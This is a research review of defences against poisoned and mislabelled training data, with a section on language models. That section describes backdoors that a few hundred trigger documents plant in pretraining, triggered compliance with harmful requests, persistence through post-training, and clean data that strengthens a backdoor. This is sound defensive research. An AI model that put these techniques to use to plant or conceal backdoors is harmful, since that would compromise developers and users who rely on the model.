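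## Which other constraints limit the fitting of bad training points?

Researchers have tried to limit the fitting of bad training points by penalising large weights, adjusting the network's width, changing the loss or the optimiser, and deleting suspicious examples. These methods usually keep the linear head, and each helps only against some kinds of bad data. Only activation clustering seems to have been compared directly with an RBF layer, and the RBF layer detected more of the poisoned images when they were sparse.

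### Penalties on weights and features

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (*Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, 2020) tested weight decay against an attacker who adds training points to raise the overall error. They added (e^λ/2)|w|² to the loss, so a larger λ keeps the weights w smaller. The tasks were to tell 0 from 8 in MNIST, T-shirts from pullovers in Fashion-MNIST, and dogs from fish in ImageNet. Each training set had 512 clean examples, to which the attacker added up to 85 poisoned ones.

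An earlier study found weight decay to be weak protection, but it kept the penalty strength λ fixed as the amount of poison grew. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead chose the λ that gave the lowest loss on 171 trusted examples, and this value rose with the amount of poison. For a network with two hidden layers on the dogs and fish data, test error reached 12% with almost no penalty. With the tuned penalty, it rose moderately and then levelled off. A strong fixed penalty also resisted the attack but, unlike the tuned penalty, raised the error when there was no poison.

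The method needs trusted examples, here a third as many as the clean training examples. It would also be unlikely to react to a backdoor, because a backdoor hardly changes the error on clean examples.

Truong and colleagues tested penalties on features against a backdoor. They trained ResNet-50 on photographs of five kinds of flower, with a black square as the trigger. The most effective penalty was the soft nearest neighbour loss, which for an example with feature vector z_i is

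−ln [ Σ_{same label} exp(−|z_i − z_j|²/T) / Σ_{all others} exp(−|z_i − z_k|²/T) ].

The penalty is low when an example's close neighbours share its label, and T sets the size of the neighbourhood. (The paper's formula sums over different labels in the numerator, presumably a misprint, because minimising it would mix the classes.) The penalty lowered the average attack success rate from 82% to 51%, reduced clean accuracy only marginally, and needed no clean reference data. Results varied widely over the 50 runs. Two other penalties had smaller effects, and manifold mixup, which trains on blends of feature vectors, did not reduce the average success rate.

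Tighter clusters can therefore weaken a backdoor even without a distance head, although an attack that succeeds 51% of the time is still a serious problem. Retraining on clean photographs worked much better. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of the black square from 74% to 4% and left accuracy at 74%, but it required a clean set of about a fifth of all the data.

### Network width

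Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied whether a network can be too wide to resist poisoned training data. Their theory covers networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, trained on two classes that are separable by a margin in the feature space of an infinitely wide network. It guarantees a low error only if m lies between a lower and an upper limit.

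The largest permitted width m is proportional to 1/S², where S is the total distance by which the attacker alters the training inputs, so doubling S cuts the maximum width to a quarter. The limit exists because the bound on how much an altered input can change the loss grows with √m.

Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 varied the width of convolutional networks from 10 to 100,000. With clean training data, accuracy on clean test images rose steadily with width. With poisoned data, it rose, reached a plateau and then fell. A narrower network may therefore be less affected by poisoned data, but it is somewhat less accurate when the training data is clean. Training it requires no clean reference data, but choosing the best width requires some correctly labelled images.

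Reducing a network's width is not a dependable defence against bad training points. The theory does not prove that excess width does harm, since a network may still do well where the guarantee no longer applies. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that test error fell again as ResNets grew beyond the size needed to fit wrong labels.

### Losses that tolerate random label errors

Suppose that a random class replaces each label with probability q. For an example with true class y and scores s, the expected loss is

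(1 − q) L(s, y) + (q/K) Σ_k L(s, k),

where K is the number of classes. If the sum over classes is the same for all scores, the second term is constant, and the noise doesn't change which classifier has the lowest expected loss. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, review losses with this property, which they call symmetric.

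One constraint is to use the mean absolute error as the loss. This is 1 − p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of the label. Summed over all K classes, the loss is always K − 1. Its gradient with respect to the label's score has size p_y(1 − p_y), compared with 1 − p_y for cross-entropy. If a cat is labelled "truck" and the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.01, the gradient for the "truck" score has size 0.0099 instead of 0.99.

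An untrained network with 100 classes also gives correct labels a probability of about 0.01, so it learns from them slowly too. In the experiments that Lemire Paquin and colleagues review, cross-entropy eventually fitted much more of the noise, but it often gave better accuracy when the labels were clean. Generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p_y^a)/a, is a compromise between the two. With a = 0.5, the pull in the example is about 0.1.

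The symmetry theorem concerns the average loss over the whole distribution, so it does not rule out memorising a finite training set. The mean absolute error on that set is zero when the network fits every label, including the wrong ones. In practice, mean absolute error resists memorisation because its gradients are too small for training to reach that solution quickly.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues also prove that every loss splits into a symmetric part and a part that ignores the label. We can apply this to the squared distance in an RBF layer. If the prototypes W_k are fixed, have equal lengths and sum to zero, then

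|z − W_y|² = −2W_y · z + |z|² + constant.

The first term is symmetric, and |z|² does not depend on the label. With random label errors, the feature vector with the lowest expected loss is (1 − q)W_y, which is still closest to the correct prototype. This supports the attraction term in the RBF loss, but the result again holds only on average.

Researchers studying robust losses have paid little attention to distances. None of the fifteen rival losses listed in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) measures distance to a prototype.

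### Using early predictions to resist later memorisation

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, use the tendency of networks to learn correct labels before wrong ones. For each training example they keep a running average t of the network's predicted probabilities p. They then add

λ ln(1 − p · t)

to the cross-entropy loss. This term decreases as the current prediction agrees more closely with the earlier ones.

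Suppose a network with two classes has learned to give a cat photograph a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "truck", with t equal to p. If the label is "truck", cross-entropy pulls the scores towards "truck" with a force of 0.9, and the extra term pulls them towards "cat" with a force of 0.4λ. With λ = 3, the extra term's force is 1.2, which is larger, so the network keeps its original answer. If the label is "cat", cross-entropy pulls towards "cat" with a force of only 0.1, but the extra term adds 1.2 in the same direction. Correctly labelled examples therefore keep their influence after the network has learned them.

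The table gives the percentage test accuracy of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. The label noise is uniform in the first four columns, while in the last column labels change mainly to similar classes. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a multiple of the mean absolute error to ordinary cross-entropy.

| Loss | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40%, similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.0 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 53.8 | 80.1 |
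| Generalised cross-entropy | 89.8 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 64.1 | 76.7 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 89.8 | 87.1 | 82.8 | 68.1 | 82.5 |
| Early-learning regularisation | 91.2 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 73.9 | 90.1 |

Generalised cross-entropy did worse than ordinary cross-entropy when images were mostly mislabelled as similar classes, so a method that works with uniform noise may not work with more realistic errors. On Clothing1M, a set of a million images from shopping websites in which an estimated 38.5% of labels are wrong, early-learning regularisation raised accuracy from 69.1% to 72.9%.

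The method does not require a clean subset of the training data. Liu and colleagues did not report results without label noise, so it is unknown whether the method lowers accuracy when the training labels are correct. It could do so on the rare examples whose labels Feldman considers worth memorising, because the extra term would preserve the network's early mistakes on them. The term could also preserve a backdoor if the network learns the trigger early.

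### Changing the direction of updates

Mai (2026), in *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics*, leaves the loss alone and removes part of each update. If w contains the weights of one layer and g their gradient, the new gradient is

g − (g · w / |w|²) w,

rescaled to the length of g. It is perpendicular to w, so a small step along it turns the weight vector but hardly changes its length. Litman and Guo's optimiser instead suppresses updates on which the training examples disagree.

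Mai trained small networks on 500 MNIST digits with 30% label noise. For a convolutional network, average test accuracy over five runs rose from 52.2% to 69.0%, while training accuracy fell from 96.8% to 71.2%. The network also fitted fewer of the wrong labels. For a fully connected network, test accuracy rose from 64.0% to 67.7%.

The effect was weaker with 48,000 digits, where the gradients were already almost perpendicular to the weights. When ResNet-18 was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20% noise, it eventually memorised the wrong labels with or without the method. On clean CIFAR-10 labels, the method was competitive but had no consistent advantage. It needs no clean reference data, but Mai did not systematically compare it with weight decay or early stopping, which are simpler.

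### Fixed heads and the Poison Frogs experiment

A fixed head gives each class a weight vector that never changes, for example one of the evenly spaced directions of neural collapse, so training adjusts only the extractor. The head therefore cannot fit a wrong label by putting a large weight on one unusual feature. A fixed head needs no clean reference data, and it should reduce clean accuracy only slightly, because trained heads tend towards the same arrangement.

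Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for two-layer networks with a fixed head, where each output weight is +1 or −1. The guarantee covers random label flips at a rate that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples this is about 0.4%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Such networks may tolerate more, but the theorem doesn't show that fixing the head makes them robust to substantial noise.

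An experiment with poisoned images suggests why a fixed head may not be enough. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) poisoned the training data with correctly labelled images whose features lay close to those of a target image from another class. They first froze a pretrained extractor and retrained only the head to tell dogs from fish. A single poisoned image rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, and the network misclassified the target in all 1,099 trials. Accuracy on other test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%.

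The attack with a single poisoned image failed when they retrained all layers of a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10. The boundary stayed where it was, and the extractor moved the poisoned image back among the images of its labelled class, while the target remained in its own class. With 50 poisoned images made to resemble the target more closely, the extractor could no longer separate them from it. The poisoned images moved the target into the wrong class in about 60% of trials with a bird as the target and dogs as the poison, although the boundary still moved by only a fraction of a degree.

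A fixed head would probably not have stopped this second attack, since the head barely moved. An RBF layer with a trainable extractor would probably not have stopped it either. But with a frozen extractor, an RBF layer could help considerably, because a single image hardly moves a prototype that is the average of many. Truong and colleagues cite related work on a Gaussian mixture loss, which models each class as a cluster around a mean, and note that it can partly mitigate poisoning, though they did not test it themselves.

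### Filtering examples by their features

Filters search feature space for poisoned examples and delete them before the final training. Activation clustering looks for separate groups within each class, while the spectral signatures method finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and removes the examples furthest along it.

Spectral signatures work only if the poison changes the direction in which a class's features vary most. Suppose a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and the poison shifts the features of those examples by a distance D. This adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance in the direction of the shift. With 5% poison and a shift of 10 units, the added variance is 4.75. With a shift of 2 units it is only 0.19, which ordinary variation between photographs could easily hide.

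*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that deletes a training example if its label is not the most common one among its k nearest neighbours in feature space. If k is more than twice the number of poisoned images, the poisoned images cannot form a majority in any neighbourhood.

They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 against two attacks that use correctly labelled images. The first, feature collision, is the attack from the Poison Frogs experiment. The second, the convex polytope attack, surrounds the target in feature space with several poisoned images.

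| Filter | Feature collision: poison removed | Clean images removed | Convex polytope: poison removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from class average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class support vector machine | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |

With the nearest-neighbour filter, test accuracy was 74.6% in the first experiment and 93.9% in the second, where undefended networks reached about 94%. The filter needs an extractor that has not learned from the poison, and Peri and colleagues trained theirs on clean images. When the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the other classes, the filter worked less well until Peri and colleagues duplicated that class's images.

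Filtering by distance from the class average is the method most similar to using an RBF layer to find poisoned images, and it missed half of the feature-collision images. The support vector machine used a radial basis kernel, but it was a separate outlier detector, so its poor results are not evidence about RBF heads.

### When poison does not stand apart

De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, tested filters on a training set with a larger share of poison, 14%. They retrained only the head, using 50 CIFAR-10 images per class. The table gives average attack success rates for four architectures, counting only attacks that always succeeded without a defence. Bullseye polytope is a stronger version of the convex polytope attack. Gradient matching chooses poison for its effect on training rather than its position in feature space.

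| Filter | Feature collision | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 8.4% | 66.1% | 47.7% | 87.4–89.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 2.9% | 55.4% | 66.0% | 64.6–85.1% |
| Class averages at many layers | 2.9% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 89.6% |

With 500 training images, 14% poison is about 70 images, more than the 50 clean images in the target's class. Poisoned images can then outnumber clean ones in a neighbourhood, and they make up much of the variation that spectral signatures treat as normal. Accuracy without poison was 89.6%, so spectral signatures lowered it by up to 25 points.

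De Gaspari and colleagues propose the third filter, which records the mean and variance of the signals at many layers of the extractor, averages them for each class, and deletes images that are closer to another class's average than to that of their labelled class. This is a nearest-prototype rule, but it uses information from the whole network instead of just the last hidden layer. It requires a pretrained extractor but no examples known to be clean. De Gaspari and colleagues also tested EPIC, which removes examples with isolated gradients. It stopped every attack but reduced accuracy to 74% or less.

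Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, explains mathematically how poison can be effective and still hard to see. The theory uses kernel regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Suppose m copies of a poisoned example have the label 1, and a triggered test input lies at distance r from them. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, the poison changes the prediction by

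Δ = exp(−r²/2ℓ²) m/(nλ + m),

where n is the number of training examples and λ the strength of the penalty. A defender might look for inputs where the prediction changes unusually steeply. The squared slope that the poison causes is r²Δ²/ℓ⁴.

With m = 10, nλ = 10 and ℓ = 1, Δ is 0.30 and the squared slope is 0.092 at r = 1. At r = 0.1, Δ rises to 0.50 but the squared slope falls to 0.0025, so the backdoor is stronger but much harder to detect by this test. With a linear kernel, Δ and the squared slope always rise together. Measuring similarity by distance therefore does not ensure that poisoned points are easy to detect.

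Granziol found a similar closeness in the features of a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. Adding the trigger to images from the nine other classes reduced the distance between each class's average features and the target class's average from 5.1–6.2 units to 1.1–1.8. Allowing for the spread within each class, triggered images typically lay 1.5 to 2.5 units from the target class's average and genuine images of that class about 2.2, so distance from the average could hardly have separated them. Burruss and colleagues' nearly perfect separation may therefore depend on their loss, the bounded features or the length of training.

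As a defence, Granziol adds a penalty, with strength κ, on the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the image. The table gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate for networks trained with random crops and flips on CIFAR images, 2% of which were poisoned.

| Penalty κ | 90 epochs | 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% / 82.1% | 84.2% / 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% / 72.0% | 82.3% / 82.0% |
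| 100,000 | 75.2% / 6.6% | 79.1% / 70.7% |

The penalty needs no clean reference data, but at 90 epochs the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by almost 6 points compared with the weakest. Granziol proves that the penalty reduces a kernel method's ability to fit data, and concludes that no defence can eliminate poisoning without such a loss. But the proof covers only this penalty, and the filter of De Gaspari and colleagues stopped most of the attacks they tested, with almost no loss of accuracy. Granziol also describes the penalised networks as immune to poisoning, but with five times as much training the backdoor worked on 71% of triggered images even under the strongest penalty.

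## Do these findings hold for language models and image generators?

Language models and image generators also memorise training data, but some of the results for image classifiers do not apply to them. A large language model trains on far more text than it can store, so it can't fit every example, yet a few hundred poisoned documents can still give it a backdoor. Fitting the training images too closely harms diffusion models, a widely used kind of image generator, and a larger network doesn't fix this. Researchers have tried distance-based heads in language models, but apparently nobody has published a test of one against poisoned text.

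### How language models differ from image classifiers

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It is therefore a classifier with one class per token. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, according to *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), but its smallest version has only 768 features. The evenly spaced arrangement of neural collapse needs almost as many dimensions as classes, so it can't occur in that version.

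Many texts also have no single correct next token. Suppose that "The cat sat on the" continues with "mat" half the time, "floor" 30% of the time and "sofa" 20% of the time. The lowest cross-entropy loss a model can reach on this training text is then 1.03, unless it memorises which word followed in which document. In an RBF layer, the three words' prototypes would all attract the same feature vector, and the attraction terms alone would place it at the prototypes' weighted average. A large distance from every prototype could then mean that several continuations are plausible, rather than that the example is bad.

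The classifiers in earlier sections often trained on the same data hundreds of times. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a language model may train on most of its text only once. One recent model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 tokens per weight. Fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model using a smaller dataset, can involve many passes over the data, so it is closer to the classifier experiments.

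### How much can a language model memorise?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation by compression. If a model gives a text x the probability p(x), a compression program can use the model to store x in about −log₂ p(x) bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data. Unintended memorisation is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond the reference:

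log₂ max(p_model(x), p_ref(x)) − log₂ p_ref(x).

If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁷⁰, the trained model has memorised 30 bits of it. If the text is a sum that both models can compute, the measured memorisation is close to zero, even if the trained model can output the answer word for word. Feldman's score requires training with and without an example, whereas this measure needs only one trained model and a reference model.

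Small transformers trained on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn, show the most that a model can store. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Memorisation rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 6.86 million weights can store about 35,000 of these sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

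These figures depend on the set-up, and they are lower bounds because training may not find the best possible weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimated only about 0.78 bits per weight for small transformers trained on random labels. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits.

With real text, models first memorised individual sequences. Test loss rose as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell once the dataset exceeded it. This is double descent over dataset size, and it fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that test error peaks where a model can only just fit its data. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them, so it learns general patterns. Models trained on large datasets without duplicates completed training sequences word for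 word no more often than unseen ones.

At 3.6 bits per weight, the model with 8 billion weights could store 3.6 gigabytes, about 0.05% of its 7 terabytes of training text, so it can memorise very little of the average document. But this limit does not protect it against a small group of documents that all teach the same rule.

### Backdoors from a few hundred documents

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether larger training sets weaken the effect of poisoned documents (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They measured how much the trigger raised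 the perplexity of the model's output (the exponential of the average loss per token) and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share needed fell more than 20-fold while the number of documents stayed the same. Larger models might learn from fewer examples, which could partly offset the effect of diluting the poison with more clean data. However, the attack worked about equally well when the researchers trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data.

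They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate.

Even the smallest model has enough capacity to store such an attack. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. Even at 18 bits per token, storing them all would take only 0.35% of the model's capacity, assuming 3.6 bits per weight, and storing the rule "gibberish after the trigger" takes far less. Clean documents don't contradict this rule because they lack the trigger. For the same reason, the attack in Manoj and Blum's theorem doesn't need more poisoned data when there is more clean data.

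When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text alone, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, for reasons they could not explain. They tested only simple behaviours and did not check whether the backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

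Later evidence on post-training is mixed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor from pretraining can survive clean post-training, and that its success rate rose with model size when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models lost more of the poison's effect. After clean instruction tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The poison in this second study had no trigger and made models favour one company over a rival. Ordinary training text can directly contradict such a preference, which may explain the difference between the studies.

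Damage to a model's general quality does depend on the share of training data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted larger fractions of the pretraining text and found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text followed a power law in the corrupted fraction. Adding clean data therefore reduces this harm, though it may leave a backdoor intact.

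### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even make a backdoor work that would otherwise have failed. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained German, and the copy never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 for other users, which the model had written without the German instruction. This copy answered 72% of prompts from "Michael" in German, and none of the prompts from other users.

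Longer training does not explain the change, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the German rate was zero when all or none were poisoned and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were.

They found the same effect in a small MNIST classifier. They labelled 500 digits from 0 to 4 as "7" and added a white patch to each. The training set also contained correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network then classified 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7". When they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4, the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%.

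In the poisoned data alone, the patch always appears on digits from 0 to 4, so the network can fit the labels by learning that these shapes mean "7". Clean digits from 0 to 4 rule this out, and the patch becomes the only reliable clue. Clarke and colleagues describe the language experiment in the same way, using linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. One feature stands for the task (continuing lists of numbers) and another for the trigger (the name). The share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation with the trigger is

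L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. The table uses their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, with q = 1.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples without the trigger | Normal conversations with the trigger | L |
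|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.29 |

The last row follows from the same model, because each normal conversation containing the trigger adds one to c. These conversations directly contradict the backdoor, but a defender would have to know the trigger to write them.

The model also predicts that unrelated clean data has no effect. Consistent with this, the German rate fell to zero when the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions. However, the model doesn't explain why a second language model learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists alone, or why the backdoor failed when the researchers used a simpler optimiser. Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments cover only two small language models.

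More clean data is therefore a poor defence against a backdoor, although it helps against random errors and general corruption. In the experiments with number lists, adding clean lists lowered the German rate only once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned list on average. But the poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues were almost certainly sparser than that and still worked, so there is no general threshold below which poison is harmless. The results also weaken the case for testing a suspicious dataset by training on it alone, since it may do harm only after it is mixed with clean data.

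### Why overfitting is not benign in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. During training, researchers add noise to real images, and the network learns the score, which is the direction in which a noisy image's probability increases fastest. If the network fits the training set exactly, the score it learns at low noise points towards the nearest training image, so the model reproduces its training images instead of generating new ones.

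Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, proved that the errors of the score on training and new images can't both be small unless the training set is extremely large. For one common weighting of the noise levels, the number of training images must be at least

(8σ√d)^(−m/2),

where d is the number of pixel values, m is the intrinsic dimension of the images, and σ is the standard deviation of the weakest noise. The reason is that one score would have to fit both the noisy training images and noisy images in general, so the two distributions must nearly coincide. With little noise, the training images are separate specks in the space of all images, and the number of specks needed to fill that space grows exponentially with its dimension.

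For photographs with 3,072 pixel values and σ = 0.0001, the formula requires about 3 × 10¹³ images if m is 20 and about 10²⁷ if m is 40. But for photographs of this size, it requires less than one image when σ is between about 0.004 and 0.045, the range corresponding to the cut-offs that Farghly and colleagues describe as common. At realistic noise levels, their simplified model and experiments are better evidence for their conclusion that benign overfitting won't occur in most practical settings.

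The simplified model shows how diffusion differs from regression. If images have variance 1 in every direction and there are fewer training images than dimensions, some directions are perpendicular to all the training images. In regression, the training data don't determine the coefficients in these directions, and the smallest-norm solution sets them to zero, which can be harmless.

In a diffusion model, the added noise varies in every direction, so the training loss determines every coefficient. If x is the position of a noisy image along an unused direction and the noise has variance σ² = 0.01, the true score in that direction is −x/(1 + σ²), or −0.99x. In the training data, only the noise varies in this direction, so the fitted score is −x/σ², or −100x. The average squared error is about 9,900 and grows without limit as the noise shrinks. Once the network is wide enough to fit this solution,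 making it wider does not change the fit, so there is no second descent.

Stopping training early avoids most of this error. If the coefficient starts at zero, its value after training for a time τ is

−(1 − exp(−2σ⁴τ))/σ².

With σ² = 0.01, the coefficient is −0.995 at τ = 50, which is almost exactly right, but it reaches −18 at τ = 1,000 and −100 at τ = 50,000. The network is much quicker to fit the directions in which the training images vary, so it can learn from them before the other coefficients grow too large.

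Experiments with a U-Net, a convolutional network that outputs an image, were consistent with this account. Farghly and colleagues trained U-Nets of different widths on part of CIFAR-10 until they converged. As width increased, the models first produced poor images, then good new ones, and then copies of the training images, while test error fell and then rose. When training was stopped at the best time, test error no longer rose with width.

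Using one network for many noise levels also helps. In the simplified model, this acts like a penalty on large coefficients at low noise. In the U-Net experiments, training on a wider range of noise levels raised the training error, while the test error fell and then rose. Early stopping therefore has a clearer benefit here than in the experiment with cats, dogs and cars, where large classifiers did best after fitting every wrong label.

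### Distance-based heads beyond image classifiers

An RBF layer has no direct counterpart in these diffusion models, because they output a score for every pixel value rather than choosing between classes. Language models do have a suitable output layer, and two groups have replaced it with one that measures distance. In Baek and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, each token's prototype was also its input vector. Pairs of related words, such as "jump" and "jumped", were arranged more regularly than in the standard model.

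Miller-Golub and colleagues tested several distances in three kinds of language model. Cosine distance gave competitive perplexity and steadier training in GPT-style and BERT-style models. In Qwen-style models, no head was satisfactory on all measures. Neither group trained on poisoned or deliberately mislabelled text, so their results show that distance heads can work in language models, but not that they resist bad data.

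The closest related work, *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), measured how far an input's features lay from those of clean examples in trained text classifiers that already contained backdoors. This detected triggered inputs better than earlier methods for screening inputs during use. But the classifiers kept their usual heads, and an attacker can train a backdoor to keep triggered inputs close to clean ones.

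A distance head would probably help with only some kinds of poisoned text. Random gibberish after a trigger should at first lie far from the prototypes of its tokens, much like an image of a cat labelled "truck". The number lists of Clarke and colleagues look like ordinary answers to the prompts, and no single token in them is wrong, so a search for tokens far from their prototypes would find little.
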